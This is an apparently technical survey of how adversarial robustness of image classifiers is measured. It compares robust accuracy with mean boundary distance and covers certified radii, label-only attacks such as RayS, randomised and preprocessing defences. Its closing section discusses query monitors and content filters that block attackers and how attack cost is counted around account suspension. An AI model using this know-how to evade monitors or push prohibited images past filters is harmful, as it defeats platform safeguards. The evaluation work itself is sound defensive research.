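Suppose 60% of model A's test images have a boundary distance of 0.04 and the other 40% have a distance of 0.01. For model B, half the images have a distance of 0.10 and half have 0.01.

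| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.031 | 60% | 50% |
| Mean boundary distance | 0.028 | 0.055 |

Model A is more robust to an attacker who can change each pixel value by at most 0.031, but model B has almost twice the mean distance. Both results are correct and follow from the curves. Between 0.01 and 0.04, model A's curve is 10 points higher, which gives it an extra area of 0.003 under the curve. Between 0.04 and 0.10, model B's curve is 50 points higher, which gives it an extra 0.030. Model B's mean distance is therefore 0.027 larger.

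If one model's curve is never below another's, that model is at least as good on both measures. The two measures can rank the models differently only when the curves cross.

### Sixteen models ranked both ways

Chen and Gu's online leaderboard gives both numbers for 16 CIFAR-10 networks. The names in the table refer to training methods, and the reported accuracies come from the developers' own white-box tests:

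| Model | Clean accuracy | Reported robust accuracy | Robust accuracy under RayS | ADBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAR | 85.6% | 59.8% | 63.2% | 0.0480 |
| RST | 89.7% | 62.5% | 64.6% | 0.0465 |
| HYDRA | 89.0% | 57.2% | 62.1% | 0.0450 |
| MART | 87.5% | 65.0% | 62.2% | 0.0439 |
| UAT++ | 86.5% | 56.3% | 62.1% | 0.0426 |
| Pretraining | 87.1% | 57.4% | 60.1% | 0.0419 |
| Robust-overfitting | 85.3% | 58.0% | 58.6% | 0.0404 |
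| TRADES | 85.4% | 56.4% | 57.3% | 0.0403 |
| Backward smoothing | 85.3% | 54.9% | 55.1% | 0.0403 |
| Adversarial training (retrained) | 87.4% | 50.6% | 54.0% | 0.0377 |
| MMA | 84.4% | 47.2% | 47.7% | 0.0345 |
| Adversarial training (original) | 87.1% | 47.0% | 50.7% | 0.0344 |
| Fast adversarial training | 83.8% | 46.1% | 50.1% | 0.0334 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 91.0% | 68.7% | 46.9% | 0.0305 |
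| Feature scattering | 91.3% | 60.6% | 44.5% | 0.0301 |
| Sensible adversarial training | 91.9% | 57.2% | 43.9% | 0.0288 |

ADBD and accuracy under RayS rank these models almost identically. Their Spearman rank correlation is 0.98, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. Only four of the 120 pairs of models change order, and two of those pairs are nearly tied on one measure. HYDRA and MART differ by 0.1 points in accuracy, and MMA and the original adversarially trained network differ by 0.0001 in ADBD.

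The other two reversals are larger. In the first, WAR has the highest ADBD, but RST has the highest accuracy under RayS. RST leads WAR by 4.1 points on unaltered images and by 1.4 points at ε = 0.031. If the lead shrinks linearly between those two values of ε, this range adds about 0.0009 more to RST's ADBD than to WAR's. WAR's ADBD is 0.0015 higher overall, so the range beyond 0.031 must add about 0.0024 more to WAR's. RST is therefore the better choice if only changes up to 8/255 (about 0.031) matter. In the second reversal, MMA has a larger ADBD than fast adversarial training (0.0345 against 0.0334) but a lower accuracy under RayS (47.7% against 50.1%).

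Distances beyond the usual limit make up a large part of ADBD. If WAR's curve is roughly straight up to 0.031, the area under that part is about 0.023, less than half of WAR's ADBD. For sensible adversarial training, about 73% of the area lies below the limit.

The correlation between ADBD and the developers' reported accuracy is only 0.28, mostly because weak attacks made some of the reported accuracies too high. Without the three overrated defences at the bottom of the table, it rises to 0.88. The correlation of 0.98 makes ADBD look slightly better than it is, because RayS produced both the distances and the accuracies. If RayS works badly on a network, both will be too high.

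Chen and Gu recommend using ADBD to complement robust accuracy, and the leaderboard supports this advice. For these models, ADBD adds little to the ranking and is mainly useful for showing which models keep more of their robustness at perturbations beyond 8/255.

### Objections to a single limit

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, Dong, Fu and colleagues tested 15 attacks on 16 networks, eight for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. They found that which of two defences is more robust can depend on the perturbation limit or the number of attack steps. They recommend plotting accuracy against both.

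Two of their CIFAR-10 defences show how this happens. Convex is a training method that comes with certificates, and its developers designed it for a limit of only 2/255. RSE (random self-ensemble) adds random noise inside the network and averages the predictions. BIM and MIM are close relatives of PGD. The table gives the median L∞ distance, with accuracy at 8/255 in brackets:

| Attack | Convex | RSE |
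|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.017 (36.6%) | 0.020 (29.0%) |
| BIM | 0.016 (34.3%) | 0.018 (23.5%) |
| MIM | 0.016 (34.9%) | 0.019 (25.1%) |
| DeepFool | 0.015 (32.9%) | 0.021 (35.9%) |

Under the first three attacks, RSE has the larger median distance, but Convex has the higher accuracy at 8/255. RSE has 86.1% accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 66.3% for Convex, but its accuracy falls faster as the perturbation limit grows. Under BIM, the two accuracy curves must cross between 0.016 and 0.031. An evaluator who used 4/255 would probably rank RSE above Convex.

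RSE is ahead on both measures under DeepFool, apparently because DeepFool works less well than BIM on RSE. Convex is ahead at 8/255, by 32.9% to 23.5%, if the evaluator uses each network's lowest accuracy under the four attacks.

Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, object that nobody has rigorously justified the usual limits on perturbation size. They also suggest reinterpreting the supposed trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. Clean accuracy is robust accuracy at ε = 0, so a model that gives up clean accuracy for accuracy at ε = 8/255 may just be most robust at a different limit.

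A limit that is too large can make robust accuracy useless for comparing models. Liang and colleagues examined an earlier test that allowed changes up to a perceptual distance of 0.5, a measure that compares how a neural network internally represents two images. They searched for the nearest errors on 85 ImageNet images, and all of them were well within that limit. A perfect attack at such a limit succeeds on every image, so robust accuracy cannot distinguish this model from a much weaker one, but the distances to the nearest errors still can.

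Liang and colleagues also argue that the boundary distance is a more reliable measure, because many errors may lie within ε and attacks differ in which kinds they find, while there is only one smallest distance. I find this argument weak, because robust accuracy doesn't depend on which error an attack finds, as long as it finds one. An attack that looks for the smallest distance also has to keep searching after its first success, and can stop too early.

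Errors in the estimated distances also affect the mean more than they affect robust accuracy. If an attack overestimates every distance by 10%, the mean rises by 10%, but only images with true distances between 0.028 and 0.031 are wrongly counted as robust at 0.031. On a curve as steep as WAR's, those images are about 2% of the test set.

### Reasons to keep a fixed limit

A fixed limit can represent a specific threat. If a system rejects any image that differs from a trusted copy by more than 8/255, the operator needs to know how many images are safe up to 8/255. Whether the nearest error is at 0.04 or 0.10 makes no difference to that operator, so model A from the earlier example is the better choice. However, few real systems have such a precise limit.

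Even without a precise threat, there is good reason to limit the credit given for distance, because the change should not alter the image's correct label. RobustBench justifies its limits this way. A classifier is no better for still outputting "cat" after a change has turned a cat image uniformly grey. On ordinary photographs, the limit of 8/255 is well below the size of such a change. ADBD has no cut-off, so an extra 0.01 of distance counts equally at 0.02 and at 0.40.

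Using the same limit for every model also makes their results comparable. It takes less computation too, because an attack can stop on an image once it finds any error within the limit.

The fixed limit has a drawback for training as well as for ranking. Increasing an image's boundary distance from 0.030 to 0.032 raises robust accuracy at 0.031, but increasing it from 0 to 0.029 does not. A developer who tunes a model for robust accuracy has no reason to increase the distance for images that are unlikely to reach the limit.

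### Certified averages and easy images

The most detailed criticism of averages concerns a different quantity. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, studied classifiers that come with a certificate. Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to an image many times and returns the label that a base network gives most often. If that label has probability p_A under noise of standard deviation σ, and p_A is at least one half, no change smaller than

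R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

in L2 norm can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean of R over the test set, with misclassified images counted as zero. It is therefore the area under a curve of certified accuracy, just as ADBD is the area under the robustness curve.

#### A trivial classifier with a huge average

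Sun and colleagues prove that a classifier that always predicts the same class can have an arbitrarily large ACR. Noise never changes its prediction, so p_A is 1 and R would be infinite. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate p_A from N noisy copies, so the certified radius is finite but grows with N.

They compare this constant classifier with a useful one on a test set with two equally common classes. The useful classifier is right on every image with p_A = 0.9. With σ = 1, the ACRs are:

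| Noisy copies per image | Constant classifier | Useful classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice. Beyond 200 copies, the constant classifier always wins, because the useful one's radius can never exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28.

The argument also applies to ADBD, but less strongly. A CIFAR-10 classifier that labels everything "cat" is right on 10% of the test set, and no change to a cat image will produce an error. The released RayS code starts with an all-white image as its provisional result and keeps it if no query returns a wrong label. For each cat image it therefore records the L∞ distance to white, which is close to 1 if the image contains a nearly black pixel. For all other images it records a distance of almost zero. The classifier's ADBD is therefore a little under 0.1, about twice WAR's, although its robust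 accuracy is only 10%.

Excluding constant classifiers would not solve the problem. A classifier could answer "dog" when the average pixel value exceeds 0.9 and "cat" otherwise. A cat image with an average of 0.5 would then have a boundary distance of at least 0.4. If most cat images are like this, ADBD is about 0.04, similar to that of TRADES. The pixel range limits each distance to 1, but one image at distance 1 still adds as much to the mean as 25 images at 0.04.

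Listing clean accuracy next to ADBD, as Chen and Gu's leaderboard does, would make it obvious that neither classifier is good. Milder cases are harder to notice, such as when a model has a higher ADBD because a minority of its images lie very far from the boundary.

#### Gains on easy images

Another problem with certified radii is that small improvements on images that are already easy can outweigh large improvements on difficult ones, because the function Φ⁻¹ becomes extremely steep as p_A approaches 1. Sun and colleagues calculate that raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from 2.3σ to 3.0σ, the same increase as raising p_A from 0 to 0.76. ADBD avoids this because an extra 0.01 of distance adds the same amount to the sum, whichever image gains it.

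Although ADBD gives every image equal weight, developers may not improve every image equally. If it is easier to add 0.01 to the boundary distance of an image at 0.06 than to that of one at 0.005, developers who try to maximise ADBD will work on the first kind. Sun and colleagues showed that developers can raise ACR by concentrating on easy images. They discarded difficult images partway through training, showed the network the easy ones more often, and searched for noise that still fooled it on those. On CIFAR-10, the network reached a higher ACR than any earlier method they compared.

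With σ = 0.5, its certified accuracy compares with that of ordinary training on noisy images as follows:

| Training | ACR | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noisy training | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 4.8% |
| Focus on easy images | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 23.0% |

The average certified radius (ACR) rose by 35% while accuracy at radius 0 fell by more than nine points. Sun and colleagues also surveyed 13 papers on randomized smoothing from major conferences. Seven claimed the best results so far based on ACR alone, without an improvement at every radius.

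Developers were not optimising the leaderboard models for ADBD, so the close agreement between ADBD and accuracy on those models doesn't show what would happen if they did. Sun and colleagues recommend abandoning ACR and instead reporting the best certified accuracy at each of several radii, or the distribution of p_A if the number of noisy copies varies. Abandoning ADBD seems too drastic, because it lacks ACR's steep weighting, but the case for also showing the curve of accuracy against radius is equally good.

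More noisy copies usually raise the average certified radius towards its true value, while more queries can only lower an attack's average distance estimate. Evaluators should therefore use the same number of copies or queries for every model they compare.

### Medians, percentiles and capped averages

The median distance is the perturbation limit at which robust accuracy falls to 50%. A few very distant images cannot affect it. The constant classifier misclassifies 90% of its images, so its median is zero however far the other 10% are from the boundary. But networks with the same median can have very different accuracies at other limits. Under BIM, two other networks in Dong and colleagues' test both have a median of 0.008, but their accuracies at 8/255 are 12.2% and 3.2%.

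The median distance can also be unstable. In the two-model example, exactly half of model B's images have a distance of 0.01 and half have 0.10. If one image moves from the upper group to the lower, the median becomes 0.01, and if one moves the other way, it becomes 0.10.

Low percentiles of boundary distance describe the least protected images, but they can be uninformative because misclassified images have a distance of zero. The tenth percentile is therefore zero for any model with clean accuracy below 90%, which includes 13 of the 16 models on the leaderboard. An evaluator could instead compute the percentile over correctly classified images and report clean accuracy separately.

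Another option is to cap each distance before averaging, so that any distance above the cap c counts as c. The capped mean equals the area under the robustness curve from 0 to c. With a cap of 0.04, model A scores 0.028 and model B scores 0.025. With a cap of 0.05, model A still scores 0.028 but model B scores 0.030. The ranking changes at a cap of about 0.046, so the choice of cap needs a justification, as the choice of ε does.

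Plotting the whole curve avoids these choices. Once an evaluator has a distance for each image, plotting the curve only requires sorting the distances, with no extra attack runs. If two models' curves cross, the evaluator can't give a single ranking without deciding which distances matter.

### Estimating the whole curve

A curve is only as accurate as the attack used to produce it. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) measures how well attacks find small adversarial changes. It tested 20 attacks, in 102 implementations and over 800 configurations, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. It covers only gradient-based attacks, so it doesn't include RayS.

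AttackBench wraps the model in code that counts every forward and backward pass. When an attack has used up its budget, the wrapper stops it and keeps the closest adversarial example found so far, whereas many implementations return only their last example, which may not be the closest. Different implementations of the same attack sometimes gave very different results, and Cinà and colleagues found five programming errors.

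For each image, they take the smallest distance that any attack found. These distances give the lowest available curve, and an attack's optimality measures how close its own curve comes:

optimality = (a·ε₀ − S) / (a·ε₀ − S_best)

Here a is clean accuracy, S is the area under the attack's curve, S_best is the area under the lowest curve, and ε₀ is the limit at which the lowest curve reaches zero. Suppose clean accuracy is 90%, ε₀ is 0.10, the best mean distance is 0.030 and the attack's is 0.036. The attack's optimality is then (0.090 − 0.036)/(0.090 − 0.030) = 90%.

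The score depends heavily on the most robust image, because that image determines ε₀. If a single image has a distance of 0.30 instead of 0.10, the means barely change, but the same attack's optimality rises to 97.5%. The attack still overestimates the mean distance by about 20%, so a score close to 100% doesn't rule out a noticeable error in ADBD.

#### Combining minimum-norm attacks

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) used this score to build combinations of attacks. They started with seven minimum-norm attacks, including a version of APGD that shrinks its limit after each success and expands it otherwise. An algorithm then allocated queries in steps of 100, each time giving more to whichever attack improved average optimality most per added query. It produced combinations with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, where a query is one forward or backward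 pass.

They chose the combinations using 17 robust models and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images for each model. Under L∞, average optimality on the 13 test models was 99.29% with 4,000 queries and 99.57% with 12,000.

With 12,000 queries, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on ten of the 13 models. AutoAttack was still slightly better at the fixed limits it was built for. At the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, the combination matched or beat it on only five models, and left robust accuracy 0.2 points higher on average. The comparison over the whole curve is a little unfair to AutoAttack, because Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten limits and joined the points with straight lines. Where a curve flattens, those lines lie above it and make AutoAttack look weaker. The gaps in optimality were mostly a few tenths of a percentage point, so this could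 affect the comparison.

#### A ranking without a reference limit

To rank defences, Scionis and colleagues imagine an ideal model that has, for each image, the largest distance measured on any model in the pool. Their Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is the area under a model's curve divided by the area under the ideal model's curve. By the area identity, this is

DOI = (mean distance of the model) / (mean distance of the ideal model)

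All models in the pool share the same denominator, so ranking them by DOI gives the same order as ranking them by mean distance. Adding a stronger model to the pool lowers the other models' scores but doesn't change their order. DOI is in effect a rescaled ADBD that uses gradient attacks instead of RayS, and the objections to averages apply to it too.

The DOI and accuracy figures for 12,000 queries under L∞ show how often the two measures disagree. On the 20 CIFAR-10 models, their rank correlation is 0.99, close to the leaderboard's 0.98. On the ten ImageNet models, it is 0.92. The pool includes several models trained for other norms, which score poorly on both measures and raise the correlation. Near the top, the disagreements are more interesting:

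| Model (first author) | Dataset | Robust accuracy at the usual limit | DOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal | CIFAR-10 | 66.7% | 87.7% |
| Cui | CIFAR-10 | 67.9% | 83.8% |
| Wang | CIFAR-10 | 67.8% | 83.7% |
| Rodriguez-Munoz | ImageNet | 54.1% | 75.0% |
| Singh | ImageNet | 54.0% | 83.9% |

Cui's model has the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10, but Gowal's has a mean distance about 5% larger. On ImageNet, the two models in the table have nearly the same accuracy, but Singh's has a 12% larger mean distance. With 1,000 images, a one-point difference in accuracy could easily be sampling error, so the distances are more useful for comparing these models.

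Boundary distances can also distinguish between models with the same robust accuracy. Three of the CIFAR-10 models have a robust accuracy of 0% at 8/255, but their DOIs are 13.5%, 10.3% and 1.3%.

Scionis and colleagues also ranked models by their accuracy under AutoAttack at ten perturbation limits. On CIFAR-10 under L2, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places, and on ImageNet under L∞ all ten moved by at least two. These figures probably exaggerate the practical problem. At very small limits, the ranking mostly follows clean accuracy. At very large ones, every model classifies few images correctly, so small differences can move a model several places.

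The combinations can save work when a developer compares a new model with an old one. More queries can only lower the new model's curve, so if its curve after 4,000 queries is already below the old model's curve after 12,000, finishing the test won't reverse the measured result. Scionis and colleagues call such a comparison conclusive, but it applies only to the two measured curves. The old model's true curve could be lower still if the attacks worked badly on it.

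This is a real possibility for some defences because all seven attacks follow gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't fairly evaluate models with hidden gradients. They note that other attacks are simple to add, since the method only needs a distance for each image. RayS could supply these distances under L∞, but comparing its computation with that of the gradient attacks would need care because RayS uses only forward passes.

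### Finding the less protected classes

A minimum-norm attack measures a distance for each image, so an evaluator can compare groups of images as well as models. Liang and colleagues suggest using small distances to identify images on which a model is less robust. However, individual distances are noisier than averages. On 88 CIFAR-10 images, two attacks gave average L∞ distances within 0.001 of each other, but the differences on individual images had a standard deviation of 0.007.

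Averaging within each class reduces this noise. If the mean distance is 0.06 for trucks and 0.02 for cats, a model with an overall mean of 0.04 is much less robust on cats than that figure suggests. Sun and colleagues give a more serious example, a face recognition model that has a high average radius but never learns some difficult faces. Nanda and colleagues studied such differences between groups in their work on fairness.

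Robust accuracy by class can show the same problem, but only if ε is well chosen. On an undefended network, accuracy at ε = 8/255 may be 0% in every class, even if the mean distance is 0.002 in one class and 0.006 in another. Comparing whole curves of accuracy against ε for each class is better still. The curves show whether a low mean distance comes from misclassified images or from correctly classified ones close to the boundary, two problems that need different remedies.

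With 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images per class and the standard deviation of 0.03 assumed earlier, each class mean has a standard error of about 0.001. With only 1,000 images in total, or about 100 per class, the standard error rises to about 0.003. That is small enough to distinguish class means of 0.02 and 0.06, but not 0.038 and 0.040.

The attack may also treat classes differently. RayS first submits a black image. If the classifier labels it "bird", the first direction fails for every bird image, which delays the search for that class alone. This delay hardly matters with 40,000 queries, but with a few hundred it could make the classifier look more robust on bird images than it is.

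## Targets that are randomised, preprocessed or monitored

The measurements so far assume that a classifier always gives the same image the same label. Real systems often break this assumption. Some add random noise to each query, some resize or compress the image first, and some block accounts that send too many similar images. Each of these can make a label-only attack fail without moving the decision boundary.

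### The boundary of a random classifier

A randomised classifier might label the same altered image "cat" on 70% of queries and "dog" on 30%, so a single query doesn't show which side of the boundary the image is on. With two classes, the natural boundary is where the classifier returns the correct label half the time. For more classes, *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) places the boundary where the correct class and the most likely wrong class are equally probable. A cat image labelled "cat" on 40% of queries, "dog" on 35% and "deer" on 25% is therefore still on the "cat" side. A deterministic classifier that always returned the most probable label would have the same boundary.

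In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) instead count an image as adversarial if a wrong class has the highest average score. That class can differ from the most frequent label. If the correct class, "cat", leads "dog" by 1 on 60% of queries and trails by 3 on the rest, its average lead is −0.6. The image is then adversarial by average score, although most queries return "cat". An evaluator who sees only labels has to use their frequencies.

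Robust accuracy is hard to compare between noise levels. If a model replaces 10% of its labels at random, its ordinary accuracy is at most about 90%, even if the label it gives most often for each image is always right. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore prefer the median distance to the equal-probability boundary, which such replacements don't change. But that distance doesn't measure the risk from an attacker who needs only one error and can resubmit the same image. If the image gets a wrong label 10% of the time, ten attempts give a 65% chance of success.

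### Binary search with unreliable labels

If each label is right with probability 0.9, a ten-step binary search is free of errors only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. Early errors change the result most. If the boundary is at 0.3 and the search covers the interval from 0 to 1, a false "correct" label at 0.5 sends the search into the outer half, so it cannot return a radius below 0.5. The same mistake at the tenth step shifts the result by about 0.001.

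The attacker can repeat each query and take the majority label:

| Queries per step | Chance that one step is right | Chance that all ten are right | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 35% | 10 |
| 3 | 97.2% | 75% | 30 |
| 5 | 99.1% | 92% | 50 |

Stopping each vote once three labels agree is as reliable as always using five, and lowers the average total from 50 queries to about 33.

Voting works less well when the randomness comes from noise added to the image, because the labels, though reliable far from the boundary, are nearly random close to it. If each query returns the right label with probability 0.55, a majority vote over five queries is right 59% of the time.

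### How a lucky label misleads RayS

A single false label can make RayS record a radius that is too small. Suppose its best L∞ radius is 0.050 and a new direction reaches the boundary at 0.040. The direction passes the fast check, and the binary search tests 0.025. The classifier should return the correct label there, but by chance it returns a wrong one. The search continues between 0 and 0.025, gets only correct labels, and ends at 0.025. The code released by Chen and Gu stores this radius, replaces it only with a smaller one, and never tests the stored image again. If the nearest real boundary is at 0.035, the estimate is no longer an upper bound on the distance to the boundary.

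A false "correct" label is less harmful than a false "misclassified" label. It can make RayS reject a good direction or record too large a radius, but a later direction can still improve the result.

If the classifier replaces 10% of its labels at random everywhere, a robust model will appear to have almost no robustness. Even a useless direction has a 10% chance of passing the fast check and then a 10% chance of a false error at the first midpoint of the binary search, which halves the radius. This gives about ten halvings per 1,000 directions, enough to reduce the estimated radius from 0.031 to 0.00003 in roughly 2,000 queries.

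An evaluator can correct for this by resubmitting the final image, for example 100 times. If only eight of the labels are wrong, the image is still on the correctly classified side of the boundary, and the evaluator can move it outwards along the same direction until at least half are wrong. The result is again an upper bound, apart from sampling error, which is about five percentage points for 100 labels near the halfway mark. The 100 extra queries would add only 0.25% to a budget of 40,000 per image.

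### Tests of randomised defences

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested label noise on 500 MNIST images, replacing a share of the labels with random wrong ones. Their own attack, PopSkipJump, is a version of HopSkipJump for random classifiers. It models the probability of the correct label at position t on the line from the misclassified image to the original as

p(t) = e + (1 − 2e) · σ(s(t − z))

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, z is the position of the boundary, s is the steepness of the transition and e is the error rate far from the boundary. After each label, the attack updates its estimates of z, s and e, then queries the point where it expects to learn most. It also takes more samples for its estimate of the boundary's normal when the labels are noisier.

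The table shows how much each attack's median distance grew compared with the same attack on noise-free labels:

| Attack | 5% random labels | 10% random labels | Median queries at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopSkipJump | 1.05 times | 1.08 times | 17,856 |
| HopSkipJump | 3.5 times | 6.0 times | 13,333 |
| HopSkipJump, majority of three | 1.3 times | 2.2 times | 42,009 |
| Boundary Attack | 34 times | 34 times | 27,561 |
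| Boundary Attack, majority of three | 32 times | 32 times | 82,716 |

Majority voting over repeated queries helped HopSkipJump but not the Boundary Attack, probably because a single false label can move the Boundary Attack's walk into the correctly classified region, where nearly every later proposal fails. When 5% of labels are random, even voting over three queries gives about 200 false labels in 27,500 votes.

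Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested PopSkipJump against three randomised defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10: switching off random parts of the network, adding Gaussian noise to the image, and cropping and resizing it at random. After the same number of iterations, PopSkipJump reached about the same distances as HopSkipJump on the underlying network without randomness. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that the defences add almost no robustness to label-only attacks. The defences did increase the number of queries an attack needed, which could reach a million at high noise levels.

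When the boundary is flat, noise can slow a search greatly while hardly changing the distance. If the noise pushes the score up as often as down, the point at which half the labels are correct stays exactly where the boundary was. For a CIFAR-10 image with a boundary distance of 8/255, normally distributed weights, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 on every pixel value, the share of correct labels along the best sign direction falls from 84% to 16% between radii of 0.0309 and 0.0318, so the boundary is only slightly blurred. But the noise typically changes the score about 22 times as much as flipping one average sign does, so a single label is very weak evidence of whether a flip helped.

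Nguyen and colleagues added the noise to values inside the network. They tested this and other defences on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images against SignFlip, a label-only L∞ attack that flips randomly chosen signs of the change while shrinking it. The table gives accuracy without an attack, followed by accuracy under SignFlip:

| Defence | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7%, 20.5% | 96.3%, 6.4% |
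| Altered scores (AAA) | 97.7%, 20.4% | 96.3%, 5.7% |
| Noise on the image | 93.5%, 85.5% | 93.4%, 86.0% |
| Noise inside the network | 92.1%, 82.5% | 93.5%, 76.5% |

AAA misleads score-based attacks by altering the scores without changing the labels, so it gives no protection against hard-label attacks. The noise defences' high accuracy under SignFlip doesn't show that the boundary moved. Nguyen and colleagues assume in their analysis that the noise leaves the average scores unchanged. By their definition, every adversarial example for the original network then remains one for the randomised network.

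The tests with repeated queries used score-based attacks, which can average the scores across repeats. On VGG-19 with noise inside the network, SignHunter reduced accuracy to 42.4% with 10,000 single queries, and to 17.0% when it used the same budget to repeat each query ten times. With noise on the image, repeating queries lowered accuracy under attack from 21.8% to 7.6%. Much of the apparent protection therefore depended on the attacker not repeating queries.

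Repeating each query doesn't always help within a fixed budget, because it leaves fewer steps for the search. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) gave score-based attacks 10,000 queries per image. On CIFAR-10, ten repeats cut Square Attack's failure rate from 30.1% to 12.1%. On ImageNet, ten repeats raised the failure rate of NES, which estimates gradients from scores, from 76.2% to 78.1%. With ten repeats and ten times the budget, the NES failure rate fell to 69.1%.

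The size of the attacker's test steps matters too. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) reported that adding small noise to the image could neutralise most of the eight attacks tested. Qin and colleagues objected that this result overestimates the defence, because an attacker can take larger steps that stand out from the noise. On CIFAR-10, NES almost never failed when its steps were as large as the defender's noise.

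### Resizing, compression and rounding

If a system transforms each image before classifying it, the relevant boundary is that of the whole pipeline, not just the network. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) examined several such transformations as defences, including JPEG compression and reducing each colour value to 3 bits. The same network can have a different boundary with and without a transformation. In *Clipping free attacks against artificial neural networks* (2018), images altered to fool a network behind JPEG compression no longer fooled it without the compression.

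A label-only attack on the full pipeline accounts for preprocessing because every label reflects it. Testing the pipeline with adversarial images made for the network alone can greatly overstate its robustness. *MissClick* (2026) attacked models that read a screenshot and choose where to click. JPEG compression or a slight blur cut the untargeted success rate from 75.1% to below 21% on one model and from 72.9% to below 17% on another. *MissClick* warns that these results don't establish robustness against an attack that accounts for the transformations, which its own attack did not.

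Resizing can change the distance to the decision boundary even when the network stays the same. If a system halves an image's width and height by averaging each 2×2 block of pixels, changing one output value by 0.01 requires changing all four inputs by 0.01, or some of them by more. The smallest L2 change to the original is therefore twice as large as the change the network receives, while the L∞ change is the same. If the system instead keeps one pixel in four, neither distance grows, and an attacker can alter the other three pixels without affecting the label. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) found that the default resizing in the TensorFlow and OpenCV libraries was vulnerable to attacks that exploit this kind of sampling.

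Rounding creates flat regions in which nearby queries return the same label. With 3-bit colour, the permitted values are 1/7 apart, so a value already at one of them can move by up to about 0.07 without effect. But if a value is just below a rounding threshold, a tiny increase makes the rounded value jump by about 0.14. Rounding can therefore increase or decrease the boundary distance, depending on the image.

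Even the ordinary 8-bit rounding of an image file affects RayS. Every original value is a multiple of 1/255, so along a sign direction all radii between 7.5/255 and 8.5/255 produce the same rounded image. Eight halvings from a radius of 1 narrow the search to about one such step, and further queries only locate the rounding threshold. RayS would then report 7.5/255, although the network received a change of 8/255. The difference of 0.002 is about three-quarters of the ADBD gap between TRADES (0.0403) and the retrained adversarial-training network (0.0377) on Chen and Gu's leaderboard.

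Rounding also prevents RayS from detecting small improvements. On a flat boundary at 8/255, one useful sign flip shortens the radius by about 0.00002, while the next lower rounding step is 0.0039 away. Reaching that step would take about 190 such flips, but RayS discards each one because it doesn't reduce the recorded radius on its own. The attack stalls and overestimates the distance, much as gradient masking can stall a gradient attack. An evaluator who controls the pipeline can search without rounding, then round the result and test it on the complete system.

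### Monitors and the cost of a query

An attack submits many versions of nearly the same image, so some defences compare each query with earlier ones and flag or block the sender if they are too similar. This can stop an outsider from completing a search, but it does not change the label the classifier assigns to any image. Suppose a monitor blocks RayS after 300 queries, when the smallest radius RayS has found is 0.09, and the full search would have reached 0.03. The boundary distance is still at most 0.03, and anyone who already has the altered image at that radius needs to submit it only once.

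When a target has a monitor that blocks attacks, evaluators should measure the boundary distance with the monitor switched off, and separately report how many attacks finish before the monitor blocks them. They should report the second result with the share of ordinary users who trigger the monitor, since a system that blocks everyone would stop every attack. Researchers, including Liu and colleagues, have defeated such monitors in published tests.

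A plain query count can also misrepresent the difficulty of an attack because some queries cost the attacker more than others. If someone is trying to get a prohibited image past a content filter, each query that the filter still recognises as prohibited may lead to a penalty. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, write the total as

total cost = c · (queries that return the original label) + (all other queries)

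where c is the cost of a query that returns the original label, relative to any other query. Suppose c is 50. An attack with 1,000 queries, half of them expensive, costs 25,500. Another with 3,000 queries, of which 100 are expensive, costs only 7,900.

According to Salmani and colleagues, about half the queries in standard label-only attacks return the original label, which a monitored platform can count as a violation. The share is probably higher for RayS, because every direction that fails its fast check returns the original label. On a platform that suspends an account after ten violations, an attack in which half the queries are violations would last about 20 queries.

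Counting only the expensive queries can also mislead. Salmani and colleagues describe earlier attacks that made about a million cheap queries for every 100 expensive ones. With a limit of 2,400 posts per account, the cheap queries would use up about 400 accounts and the expensive ones only ten. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) adds that even a few hundred suspicious queries are enough to alert a defender. For an evaluator running RayS on their own copy of a model, every query takes one forward pass, so counting all queries equally is enough.
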